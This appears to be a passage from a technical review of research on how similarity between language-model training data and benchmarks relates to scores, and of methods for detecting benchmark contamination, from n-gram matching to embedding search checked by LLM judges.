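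The main experiment compared tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection that includes logic puzzles, questions about Hindu mythology and films to identify from emoji. For about 16 of its multiple-choice tasks, the researchers calculated six measures of similarity to the training data. The first two were the KL divergence between word-pair frequencies and the MAUVE score. The next two were the average cosine between each item and its closest match in the entire training collection, and the average cosine between each item and its 1,000 closest matches. The last two were the perplexity of the question and the perplexity of the correct answer. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to each successive token.

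The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the models' scores when the prompt contained no worked examples. The second column gives the sign the hypothesis predicts.

| Measure | Predicted sign | Pythia | T5 | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, word pairs | − | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.67 |
| MAUVE | + | −0.36 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Closest match, cosine | + | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
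| 1,000 closest matches, mean cosine | + | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.19 |
| Perplexity of the question | − | 0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Perplexity of the correct answer | − | 0.44 | 0.09 | −0.21 |

None of these correlations was statistically significant, nor were any of the 12 from runs in which T5 and Flan-T5 saw two worked examples. But the test was demanding. With 30 correlations, a few would look significant by chance, so Yauney and colleagues required a p-value below 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. With 16 tasks, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.72 to meet that threshold. An experiment of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about one time in ten.

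The results for Pythia and T5 still make a strong general relationship unlikely, because most of the values are close to zero and several have the wrong sign. Flan-T5 provides stronger evidence of a relationship. All six of its correlations in the table have the predicted sign, and the −0.67 would be significant as a single test (p = 0.005). Flan-T5 also performed best of the three models, which matters because nothing can predict where a model does well if it is only guessing. Pythia's scores were mostly within about 20 points of chance on a scale where 100 is perfect.

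The measures didn't significantly agree with one another either. For C4, the correlation between MAUVE and the closest-match cosine was −0.48, so tasks that scored as more similar on one tended to score as less similar on the other. This can happen because leaving out material that is in C4 lowers a task's MAUVE score but not its closest-match cosines. "Similarity to the training data" covers several different properties, so researchers need to specify which one a hypothesis is about.

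Finally, Yauney and colleagues compared items within each task, which removes the effect of differences in difficulty between tasks. The questions that Pythia answered correctly were not consistently closer to a document in the Pile than the ones it got wrong. For a 3-billion-parameter T5 model fine-tuned on the GLUE language-understanding tasks, they also found no relationship between correctness and similarity to either C4 or the GLUE training examples. However, they sampled at most 100 items from each BIG-bench task. With 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, they could reliably detect only a gap of more than half a standard deviation in similarity.

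### One benchmark, many training corpora

Yauney and colleagues suggested training models on corpora chosen to be closer to or further from a task. Kim and colleagues did this three years later, measuring closeness with unigram cross-entropy (UCE), which is lower when a corpus's word frequencies fit the benchmark better.

The researchers trained models from scratch on FineWeb-Edu, C4, OpenWebText and DCLM, another filtered collection of web pages. They trained models with about 400 million, 1.33 billion and 3.36 billion parameters on 8.5, 26 and 60 billion tokens respectively. OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens, so they used it only for the smallest model. The training recipe was otherwise the same for every corpus, and they tested the models on ten benchmarks.

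Lower UCE went with better scores. The table shows this for six benchmarks and the largest models, with UCE in bits followed by accuracy.

| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 11.19, 73.7% | 11.55, 70.2% | 11.65, 60.8% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 11.47, 90.8% | 11.86, 89.7% | 12.03, 83.9% |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 11.21, 46.6% | 11.06, 48.5% | 11.04, 49.0% |
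| PIQA (practical tasks) | 11.62, 75.1% | 11.49, 75.9% | 11.39, 76.3% |
| SWAG (what happens next) | 11.41, 49.4% | 11.10, 52.8% | 11.24, 50.9% |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 11.62, 42.0% | 11.16, 42.7% | 11.32, 42.3% |

The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 13 points higher on school science than the one trained on C4, but two points lower on choosing plausible endings. UCE predicted both results correctly. Comparing the two corpora on only one of these benchmarks would lead to a conclusion that the other contradicts.

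The evidence is a little weaker than ten benchmarks would suggest, because only three different orders of the corpora occur among them, and five of the ten, all tests of knowledge, share the same order. The result is closer to three independent successes than to ten, and three would happen by luck about once in 216 tries. One of the ten, MMLU, was also too hard for these models, which scored about 25% on its four-option questions, about what guessing would give.

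Some of the gaps in accuracy are also tiny. The three Social IQA scores differ by less than a point, while five small models trained on different samples of FineWeb-Edu ranged from 37.5% to 38.5% on the same test. The smallest models include an exception on SWAG, where OpenWebText had a marginally lower UCE than C4, but the model trained on OpenWebText scored 40.4% and the one trained on C4 scored 41.5%.

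The choice of measure also matters. Kim and colleagues tried four alternatives to UCE on nine of the benchmarks. Cross-entropy between word pairs, the cosine between word counts, and a perplexity measure each reproduced the order of the models' scores on seven of the nine. TF-IDF, which uses the same word counts but gives more weight to words that occur in few documents, did so on one. UCE failed by a wide margin on the BLiMP grammar test, where the model with the lowest UCE scored 61.0% and the other two scored over 80%.

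### Filtering the training text

The four corpora differ in more than word frequencies because their makers collected and cleaned them differently. To isolate the effect of similarity, Kim and colleagues filtered a single corpus. They calculated how much removing each document would change the UCE between the corpus and the pooled text of their seven commonsense benchmarks, then discarded the documents that raised it most. They trained models of 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens from the remainder. In the table, "targeted" is average accuracy on those seven benchmarks, and "other" is average accuracy on four benchmarks not used for filtering. Kim and colleagues measured UCE on samples of the text.

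| Share kept | DCLM: UCE | Targeted | Other | FineWeb-Edu: UCE | Targeted | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.075 | 58.9% | 46.6% | 11.245 | 59.1% | 42.6% |
| 80% | 10.929 | 61.0% | 46.0% | 11.069 | 61.1% | 43.3% |
| 60% | 10.871 | 61.9% | 47.3% | 10.997 | 61.3% | 43.8% |
| 40% | 10.836 | 62.2% | 46.3% | 10.944 | 61.7% | 43.2% |
| 20% | 10.801 | 62.5% | 46.2% | 10.883 | 61.9% | 43.4% |

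On DCLM, the correlation between UCE and targeted accuracy was −0.997. Accuracy rose by about 14 points for each bit that UCE fell, but every filter lowered UCE by well under one bit. Discarding 80% of DCLM lowered UCE by 0.27 bits and raised targeted accuracy by 3.6 points, and discarding 95% would have lowered UCE by only another 0.03 bits. Accuracy on the other four tasks varied with no trend. On FineWeb-Edu, targeted accuracy rose by about 8 points per bit, and most of the gain came from discarding the first 20%.

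One possible explanation is that the filter just removes bad pages. To test this, Kim and colleagues filtered both corpora for three of the other benchmarks instead (BoolQ, Social IQA and LAMBADA) and trained models with 3.33 billion parameters. These models scored 1.7 points lower on the original seven benchmarks than models trained on random pages, so a filter for one set of tasks can lower scores on another. They gained 1.2 to 1.9 points on the three new targets, but models trained with the original filter made gains within a point of these. The gains on those three benchmarks may therefore have had little to do with matching their words.

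Models trained on corpora with nearly the same UCE can also score differently. Unfiltered DCLM and the 80% version of FineWeb-Edu have UCEs of 11.075 and 11.069 bits, but the models trained on them score 2.2 points apart. This is partly because HellaSwag and SWAG supply 84% of the words in the pooled benchmarks.

Word frequencies may also be more a symptom of a good match than the cause of better scores. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, select web pages whose embeddings are close to those of benchmark questions. When Kim and colleagues tried this method on DCLM, UCE fell only from 11.17 to 11.08 bits, but the smaller model's targeted accuracy was 63.0%, slightly higher than with their own UCE filter. A third method, which compares the frequencies of words and word pairs, also reached 11.08 bits but only 59.9% accuracy,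 perhaps because it favoured short pages. The UCE filter did best in the other three combinations of corpus and model size, but the embedding method can evidently find useful pages that the UCE filter misses.

Mizrahi and colleagues chose a separate set of pages for each of ten benchmarks and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each set. Each model was the best, or tied for best, on the benchmark its pages were chosen for. The LAMBADA model scored 75.5% on LAMBADA and 26.2% on MMLU, while the MMLU model scored 59.2% on LAMBADA and 53.0% on MMLU.

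They also selected pages for all ten benchmarks at once and trained on ten times as many tokens. The resulting model averaged 66.5% on the ten benchmarks, while a model trained on pages chosen by a popular general-purpose filter averaged 64.8%. On a separate set of 39 benchmarks, the first model averaged 44.2% and the second 46.3%. Someone who compared the models only on the first ten benchmarks would have picked the one that did worse on the other 39.

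### Copied questions

Leaked test questions could produce the same pattern by both lowering UCE and raising accuracy. Kim and colleagues looked for test questions that shared a run of 13 words with the training text. On DCLM, 161 of 36,934 questions matched. With one training seed, the smaller model's advantage over random selection was 4.13 points with those questions included and 4.16 without them. They then removed every matching document from DCLM (0.13% of the total), filtered the rest again and retrained. The advantage was still 3.40 points.

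Verbatim copying is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain. But the check could have missed reworded questions, which need not share 13 consecutive words with the original, so it does not rule out contamination, although Kim and colleagues say it does. The comparison between corpora is also less reliable for some benchmarks. In a sample of FineWeb-Edu, 4.9% of SciQ items had a match, compared with 0.25% in C4, and FineWeb-Edu also produced the best SciQ score.

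### Why the results seem to conflict

The two studies changed different things. A simple model of a score makes this clearer. Let b be a benchmark and c a training corpus, and write

$$s_{bc} = e_b + g_c + \beta\,m_{bc} + \text{noise}$$

where e_b is how easy the benchmark is, g_c is how good the corpus is in general, m_bc is how well the two match, and β is the effect of the match. Yauney and colleagues compared different tasks for one model. The difference between two scores is then

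$$s_{bc}-s_{b'c} = (e_b-e_{b'}) + \beta\,(m_{bc}-m_{b'c}) + \text{noise}$$

and a large difference in ease can hide the effect of the match. Kim and colleagues compared different corpora on one benchmark, so e_b cancels and g_c takes its place. Filtering a single corpus makes the differences in g_c smaller too, though it doesn't eliminate them.

In Kim and colleagues' results, differences in ease between benchmarks are much larger than the effect of changing the corpus. For the models with 3.36 billion parameters, changing the corpus moved accuracy by at most 13 points on any benchmark, whereas with FineWeb-Edu as the corpus throughout, accuracy ranged from 25% on MMLU to 91% on SciQ. ARC-Challenge had the lowest UCE, at 11.08 bits, but the model scored only 39% on it. Across the nine benchmarks scored by accuracy, the correlation between UCE and accuracy is about 0.13, which is negligible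 and has the wrong sign. The experiment therefore shows a clear relationship between UCE and accuracy within individual benchmarks but none across them.

(UCE is a poor guide in the second comparison, because H(Q) alone varies by 1.86 bits among these researchers' benchmarks, several times the largest difference between corpora on any one benchmark.)

The results on forum posts are consistent with the same explanation. Translation changed how closely the text matched the training data but left the question the same, and scores changed as well. Asking about noon made the task much harder without affecting the match.

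If two models on a leaderboard have different training data, a closer match between one model's data and the test can account for a few points of the gap between them. But a single model's scores on two different tests are very weak evidence of which test is closer to its training data.

### What difficulty does not explain

The null result within tasks is harder to explain by differences in difficulty, because comparing questions from the same task removes most of those differences. Questions within a task still vary in difficulty, though, and the samples were small. The closest-match cosine similarities were also mostly between 0.85 and 1, so similarity may have varied too little to affect the scores, as Yauney and colleagues suggest for their benchmarks in general.

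A recent result from chemistry supports the same conclusion and controls better for difficulty. *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?* (2026) reports that pretraining improved predictions over an encoder with random weights by largely the same amount for molecules that resembled the training corpus and those that didn't. The paper measured resemblance by chemical structure, so this is only indirect evidence about benchmarks in English.

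Earlier work cited by Yauney and colleagues did find a link at the level of single words. Models more often answered arithmetic and factual questions correctly when the numbers or people in them were common in the training data. A model may answer a question about Obama better after training on thousands of pages about him, even if none of them resembles the question as a whole. A word count would capture this overlap, which an embedding of the whole question could miss.

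It is also unclear how model size changes the effect of similarity. Yauney and colleagues tested models of up to about 7 billion parameters and suggest that similarity might matter more above some larger size. The results of Mizrahi and colleagues hint at the opposite, at least for choosing training text. The best share of pages to keep rose from 3% for training runs of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to 30% for runs of 10²³, so larger runs benefited from more variety.

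Kim and colleagues also applied their filter to the web pages in the second stage of training for a 30-billion-parameter model. The model's MMLU score rose from 71.2% to 74.3% after 200 billion tokens, compared with 75.6% after about 2 trillion tokens of the usual mixture. But they did not train the model on 200 billion tokens with unfiltered pages, which might have raised its score just as much.

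The scoring method limits both studies. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers calculated the probability the model gave each option and counted the most probable one as its choice, rather than asking the model to write an answer. Training on a corpus where an option's words are common tends to make that option more probable, so word frequencies can influence the choice directly. A chatbot that reasons in writing before it answers may be less sensitive to word frequencies. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the effect persists after the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

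Similarity between training and evaluation text is more reliably linked to how well a model predicts the evaluation text than to whether it answers questions correctly. *Quantifying the Importance of Data Alignment in Downstream Model Performance* (2025) reports a strong relationship (r² = 0.8) between this similarity and the model's cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly it predicts the evaluation text. For example, a model trained on patents predicts new patents well. Such prediction is close to what training directly optimises, but it doesn't guarantee correct answers, since a model could predict every word of a forum post and still get the date of the post wrong.

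### Training on a tight cluster of problems

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct final answers. The test subtracts the model's score before RL from its score after RL on the same problems, so differences in difficulty between groups of problems matter less than in a comparison of raw scores.

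They embedded 44,785 mostly mathematical problems with the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 and grouped them into three clusters. They used the 2,000 problems closest to the centre of one cluster as the training set. They ranked the other 42,785 by cosine distance from the training set's centroid, divided them into five equal groups, and drew 80 test problems from each. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for two versions of Qwen2.5.

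| Distance from the training problems | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Closest fifth | +2.25 | +7.25 |
| Second | +1.25 | +6.50 |
| Third | 0.00 | +5.00 |
| Fourth | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| Farthest fifth | −3.75 | −2.50 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training on a narrow distribution can hurt performance on others. The steady decline in both models is good evidence that the benefit shrinks with distance, although the two models took the same problems, so they aren't independent tests. The evidence of harm is much weaker. Each problem is worth 1.25 points, so the losses in the last row amount to three problems for one model and two for the other. If a model's results before and after RL differed on eight of the 80 problems, chance in which problems were chosen would typically shift the change in accuracy by about 3.5 points in either direction.

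Distance may not be the cause of the decline either. RL could help less on the farthest problems whatever the training set, for example because they need knowledge that RL doesn't teach. Training a second model on 2,000 problems from a different cluster would help to test this. If distance causes the decline, the second model should improve most on problems near its own training set, including some that are in the farthest fifth for the first model.

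## Can similarity search find contamination?

A model can do better on tests that resemble its training data even if it has seen none of the questions. Showing that a benchmark is contaminated requires finding the training texts that reveal its items. A corpus of trillions of words is too large for people to read, so developers search it with software, and most of the methods they have disclosed look for identical strings.

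### Identical strings

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The best-known check, which OpenAI used for GPT-3 and Kim and colleagues used on DCLM, looks for shared 13-grams. A run that long rarely recurs by chance, but small edits can easily break it. A 30-word question contains 18 runs of 13 words, and replacing the tenth and twentieth words changes all of them, so the search would find nothing. Seven of the question's 23 eight-word runs would survive the same edit.

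Shorter runs produce more false alarms, because a phrase such as "Which of the following is an example of" appears in many unrelated exams. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes a way to limit these false alarms. The developers searched their training data for 8-grams from 208 benchmarks, giving rare 8-grams more weight than common ones and requiring closer matches for short items. The search flagged at most 0.026% of documents in any type of data. They acknowledge that it will not find paraphrased or translated items. It also cannot find items with fewer than eight words, such as "What is the capital of China?"

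Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, grade each item by how much of it appears in the corpus. They cut the question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, with a new piece starting at each word, and calculate the share that occurs somewhere in the corpus:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of pieces found in the corpus}}{\text{number of pieces}}$$

An item is clean if η is below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or more. Suppose a question has 50 words of five letters each, which makes 42 pieces. Replacing one word in the middle changes nine of them, so η falls from 100% to 79% and the item moves from dirty to suspicious. The bands therefore handle a small edit only slightly better than a search for the whole question would. The search is also case-sensitive.

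Xu and colleagues searched web corpora for items from 24 benchmarks. In DCLM, they flagged 27.7% of the sampled MMLU questions and 32.6% of those from ARC-Challenge as contaminated. They then used a language model to sort the flagged items by what the matching documents contained. Of the items flagged in DCLM, 82.6% appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 10.9% appeared without an answer. About 1% were false positives, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which matched a line of unrelated dialogue.

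The rates depend heavily on the corpus. In GSM8K, 0.2% of items were dirty in DCLM, 5.5% in a web crawl from early 2025 and 0.8% in another crawl from the same months. For reading comprehension tests, Xu and colleagues searched for the passage rather than the question, so SQuAD's 40.1% rate in DCLM may partly reflect web pages that the benchmark's makers drew on. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had low rates, between 0% and 1.4%, in all four corpora for which they report rates.

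### Matching similar words

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) relaxes the requirement that the words be identical. It represents each word as a vector and compares two phrases word by word using cosine similarity. The phrase's score is close to the lowest cosine, so one badly mismatched word is enough to reject it. For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", the cosines are 0.63 and 0.85, and the score is 0.62. Extra or missing words also lower the score, but words like "the" lower it less than informative ones.

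To look for contamination, Yoneda and colleagues cut each question into pieces of 10 tokens and flagged the question if at least 80% of its pieces had a match in the corpus scoring 0.6 or more. They applied this to 2,564 items from seven benchmarks, with FineWeb-Edu as the corpus. Exact matching flagged 338 items, and soft matching flagged another 36. They read all 36 and judged 29 to be genuine contamination. In 18 of these, the difference from the corpus text was something like an added comma. The other 11 used the same template with different details. For example, a question in MATH gives two numbers with a sum of 25 and a difference of 11 and asks for the larger. The corpus contains the same problem with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, followed by the solution.

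The 29 genuine finds add about 9% to the exact matches, which is useful, but they don't show how many reworded items the search missed. The search compares individual words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States" and would be unlikely to find a question that someone had completely reworded.

In the template matches, someone who memorised the answer for 139 and 19 would get the MATH question wrong, but someone who learned the method would get it right. If learning the method this way counts as contamination, the search has to look for shared solutions, and the wording may not help find them at all.

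### Different words, same solution

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of test items. They count a training text as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve its problem is enough to solve the test item.

One MBPP exercise is to find the maximum difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Olmo 3's training data includes an exercise to find the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, these are the same problem and the same short program solves both, even though the exercises look unrelated.

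Spiesberger and colleagues embedded all the post-training data and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 GB of text in total. For each test item and each of five training datasets, they shortlisted the 0.1% of texts with the highest cosine similarity. An LLM judge then classified 100 texts from each shortlist, either the closest 100 or a random 100, as duplicates or not. A stronger model rechecked the pairs that the first judge classified as duplicates.

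Every MBPP exercise had at least one semantic duplicate among its 100 closest texts, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. If the judge had read only the closest text for each item, it would have found duplicates for about 90% of MBPP exercises and 28% of CodeForces problems. For nearly half the CodeForces problems, the only duplicates were further down the list.

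The share of pairs that were duplicates rose with cosine similarity. It was under 1% below about 0.35, climbed fastest between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8. Because even the closest pairs included some that were not duplicates, no threshold with this encoder would remove the need for a judge.

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran other developers' decontamination methods on the pairs they had confirmed. The table shows the share of pairs each method would have removed.

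| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character substrings, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-gram overlap, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Full procedure for Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Full procedure for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single method removed more than about 6.5%. String matching would probably catch more in raw data, because the Olmo team had already filtered the corpus, which should have removed some of the easiest matches. But a better string search wouldn't catch many more of the pairs. When a language model sorted 2,350 of them by type, 63.2% of those from CodeForces and 42.9% of those from MBPP had the same algorithm but a different problem statement. Only 15.3% of the CodeForces pairs and 2.2% of the MBPP pairs restated the item almost word for word.

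### How far to trust the judge

To check the judge, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task. But when the test item was a special case of the training problem, it missed 30.4% of the pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of any type of non-duplicate. Because it missed duplicates more often than it wrongly accepted non-duplicates, they call their estimates lower bounds.

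That is reasonable for the share of pairs that are duplicates, but less so for the share of items with at least one duplicate. The judge accepted 4.5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs in the check. If it made such errors independently, an item compared with 100 unrelated texts would get at least one false duplicate 99% of the time. The recheck by a stronger model should have removed many of these, and a 4.5% error rate can't explain why about 40% of the MBPP shortlist passed. Still, a claim that every item has a duplicate requires a very low false positive rate, because each item had hundreds of chances to get a false match.

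The judge's instructions matter as much as its accuracy. The definition requires that learning the training problem be enough to solve the test item, but the instructions for the recheck are looser and accept a text that gives significant insight into a major part of the item.

MBPP also consists of beginner exercises. One exercise is to compute the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a one-line formula in another programming language. Any large collection of code will contain that formula, so the 100% figure partly measures how elementary the exercises are. CodeForces problems are harder to match by accident, and the easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

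### Where developers set the threshold

Developers who search by embedding usually set a minimum cosine similarity for a match. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes this choice for Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a cybersecurity chatbot. The developers started at 0.75 but found that texts about security resemble one another by default, partly because they share a specialised vocabulary. One match above 0.75 paired a benchmark question about the security risk of comparing strings with "==" with a training question about the difference between "==" and "===" in JavaScript. The developers raised the threshold to 0.8 and used an LLM judge to check matches.

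The table shows the share of benchmark items that they matched in several public training datasets.

| Benchmark | Training data | Exact match | Embedding match | Confirmed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OpenOrca | 0% | 90.6% | 0.8% |
| GSM8K | Tülu 3 | 0% | 83.0% | 4.4% |
| HumanEval | Tülu 3 | 0% | 100% | 46.3% |
| CyberMetric-500 | Tülu 3 | 0% | 28.0% | 0.6% |
| MATH | Open-Platypus | 97.8% | 99.8% | 91.0% |
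| CTIBench multiple choice | Primus-Reasoning | 33.4% | 13.5% | 10.2% |

An embedding match can be very weak evidence of contamination. Nine in ten GSM8K questions had a close text in OpenOrca, but the judge confirmed fewer than one in a hundred as contaminated. The training data is full of similar word problems. The confirmed rates may be somewhat low, because Weerawardhena and colleagues report that the judge checked only a subset of the matches.

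The last two rows are a useful test because Open-Platypus and Primus-Reasoning contain benchmark items that their makers had disclosed. The embedding search recovered almost all of MATH but found fewer of the CTIBench questions than exact matching did, possibly because it discards matches above 0.95 on the assumption that exact matching has already caught them. Embedding search therefore supplements string matching but does not replace it.

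In *IronLLM*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) also use a threshold of 0.8, for a small model designed to run on robots and in vehicles. An LLM judge and then a person check every match above the threshold. They count a text as contaminated only if it has both the same meaning and the same evaluation target as the test item, and they exclude related examples that someone wrote independently. By that rule, many of the MBPP duplicates in Olmo 3's data would not count, so the two teams could search the same corpus with the same encoder and reach opposite conclusions about MBPP.

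A threshold of 0.8 also means different things for different encoders, because they differ so much in the similarity they give to unrelated texts. Spiesberger and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the most similar 0.1% of texts instead. But a ranking always produces a shortlist, even if nothing in the corpus is close. For MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries, the highest cosine similarity was only about 0.4, and they found no duplicates when they read the matches.

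It makes sense to set the similarity threshold low when a judge will reject false matches. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses string and embedding similarity to produce a shortlist meant to miss few matches, then has a strong LLM judge check each pair. The developers removed 20,671 samples from their post-training data. These were only about 0.09% of the samples, but they matched 6.0% of the questions across 30 benchmarks. Reporting only the first percentage would make the problem look far smaller than it was for the benchmarks.

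The number of judge calls limits how low the threshold can go. Checking 100 texts from each of five datasets for each of 1,000 test items takes 500,000 calls. To reduce the computation, Spiesberger and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate their judge. On new pairs, the model for CodeForces found 84% of the duplicates, and 97% of the pairs it flagged were correct. These figures measure agreement with the original judge, so they don't account for mistakes the smaller model learned from it.

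### Do semantic duplicates raise scores?

Finding a duplicate doesn't show that it helped the model. To test whether duplicates help, Spiesberger and colleagues used MuSR, MBPP and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles about who owns what. They split each benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the "seen" items), and tested it on the original items from both halves.

They generated the semantic duplicates. Each MuSR mystery comes from a tree of facts that determines who the murderer is, so they could keep the tree and write a new story around it, or change branches that don't affect the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the model to learn from. For comparison, they also trained Olmo 3 on texts from its own corpus that were close to the benchmark by cosine similarity but not duplicates. The table shows accuracy on seen and unseen items, with a range where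 there were several versions.

| Training texts | MuSR, seen / unseen | ZebraLogic, seen / unseen | MBPP, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9% / 87.3% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% / 86.0–87.9% | 28.0–39.2% / 28.4–36.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% |
| Close texts, not duplicates | 65.3–68.6% | 22.9% | 48.8% |

Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on MuSR by about 20 points, as much as training on exact copies did. The gain was the same for mysteries whose duplicates the model had never seen. Memorised answers can't explain that second result, so the model must have learned something that applies to MuSR mysteries in general. Part of the gain came from the worked solutions, since it shrank to about 16 points when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote them.

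Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that the gain extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related ones. Their related benchmark for MuSR was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, where accuracy stayed between 27.7% and 29.8%. But Olmo 3 started at 28.3% there, only slightly above the 24% or so expected from guessing. A model that scores near chance may fail to improve for many reasons, so the flat score is weak evidence that the gain was shallow. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, whose science questions have little to do with logic puzzles.

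On MBPP, the gain did carry over. Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate set of Python problems, from 55.3% to 67.0%. This was a larger gain than on MBPP itself, which suggests that the model really improved at writing short programs. Exact duplicates added 16.6 points on the MBPP items the model had seen but only 2.4 on the others, and they lowered accuracy on HumanEval.

ZebraLogic is the hardest of the three to interpret. Spiesberger and colleagues found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data already contained verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the benchmark's test set, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to the model. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. Semantic duplicates barely raised accuracy, and the version that combined three kinds of rewriting lowered it by more than eight points.

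### Shared subjects and shared solutions

Training on the closest non-duplicates changed accuracy by less than three points on MuSR and MBPP and lowered it by 14 points on ZebraLogic (last row of the table). If training on any murder mysteries or Python exercises were enough to inflate the benchmark scores, these texts should have raised accuracy too. A text can therefore be among the nearest to a benchmark in embedding space without giving the model any advantage on it, and cosine similarity alone isn't enough to distinguish such texts from those that do.

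This comparison is weaker than it looks. Even the closest texts to MuSR were not very similar to it, with a cosine of only about 0.4. MBPP had much closer texts, but there the unseen items scored 53.6% after training on semantic duplicates and 48.8% after training on close texts, with a standard error of about 3.4 points on each figure.

The results for unseen items also complicate the distinction. A duplicate of one MuSR mystery raised accuracy on another mystery as much as on the one it duplicated, so a text doesn't have to duplicate an item to help with it. It seems to be enough that the text has the same construction and calls for the same kind of reasoning, which is true of other mysteries from the same generator but not of random web pages about crime.

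A common check for contamination is to remove the contaminated items from a benchmark and see how much the model's score changes. But if contamination raises the score on every item, the score stays inflated after the copied ones are removed. In the MuSR experiment with exact duplicates, the seen and unseen halves differed by 0.6 points, although both were more than 20 points above the original score. The same problem could affect Yang and colleagues' conclusion that contamination had a limited effect on IronLLM's scores. They based it on this check, in which the changes ranged from a loss of 1.7 points on GSM8K to a gain of 2.3 on MBPP.

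### Duplicates at a realistic rate

Training on nothing but duplicates is an extreme case, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated a more realistic rate. For MBPP, 0.1% of texts were on the shortlist and 40% of those were duplicates, which gives four duplicates of each item per 10,000 training texts. They then trained three base models either on 10,000 ordinary examples or on the same set with 500 examples replaced by duplicates of MuSR items, four for each of 125 mysteries. The table shows accuracy on the other 125 mysteries after ten passes through the data.

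| Model | Ordinary data | With semantic duplicates | With exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

The semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points in each case. For Olmo, about half of the gap appeared because the model trained on ordinary data got worse. Halfway through training, the two Olmo versions had scored 57.4% and 56.5%, while the Qwen models already showed a clear gain.

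These experiments show that a few hundred duplicates among thousands of other examples can raise scores on items that were not duplicated. The duplication rate may not be realistic, because MuSR had no duplicates in the data the researchers searched, so they took the rate from a much more ordinary kind of exercise. Duplicating 125 items at once also made one training example in 20 a MuSR-style mystery.

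The estimated duplicate rate for MBPP is hard to reconcile with the search results. Each item was compared with roughly 350 million texts, so a rate of four in 10,000 would mean 140,000 duplicates per item, but an appendix gives the number as tens to a hundred. The lower figure may include only pairs that the judge read. Even so, the true rate could be far from four in 10,000.

### Is it wrong to train on the task?

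Spiesberger and colleagues raise a fundamental objection to their own project. They assume a benchmark should measure generalization to unfamiliar problems, but developers may instead aim to bring every common task into the training data. A model trained on most of what people ask for could be very useful even if it generalized poorly. They accept this aim as valid, but reply that developers should then disclose that the test is not independent of the training data. They add that interpolating between familiar examples, however well a model does it, may not be equivalent to handling new ones.

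A company that wants a model to write short Python functions has no reason to object to training it on thousands of them, and the gain on HumanEval suggests that the training helped. But the duplicates matter a great deal if someone cites the model's MBPP score as evidence that it can reason through unfamiliar problems.

### A low average does not mean a clean benchmark

A benchmark with low average similarity to the training data can still be contaminated, because the average mostly reflects how common the benchmark's subject is in that data. If a corpus contained every item of a chess benchmark along with billions of pages about other things, the average similarity would still be low. Conversely, almost every GSM8K question has close neighbours in OpenOrca, but there are hardly any confirmed duplicates.

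Duplicates are also too rare to affect the average similarity, like the single leaked item in the earlier example. Checking each item's nearest neighbour works better, but many duplicates have only moderate cosine similarity. For CodeForces, the nearest text was usually not a duplicate.

Even a careful search that finds nothing leaves room for doubt. If a corpus contains D duplicates of an item, and a search covers a fraction f of the corpus and recognises a fraction r of the duplicates it covers, the chance that it finds none is about

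$$(1-rf)^D$$

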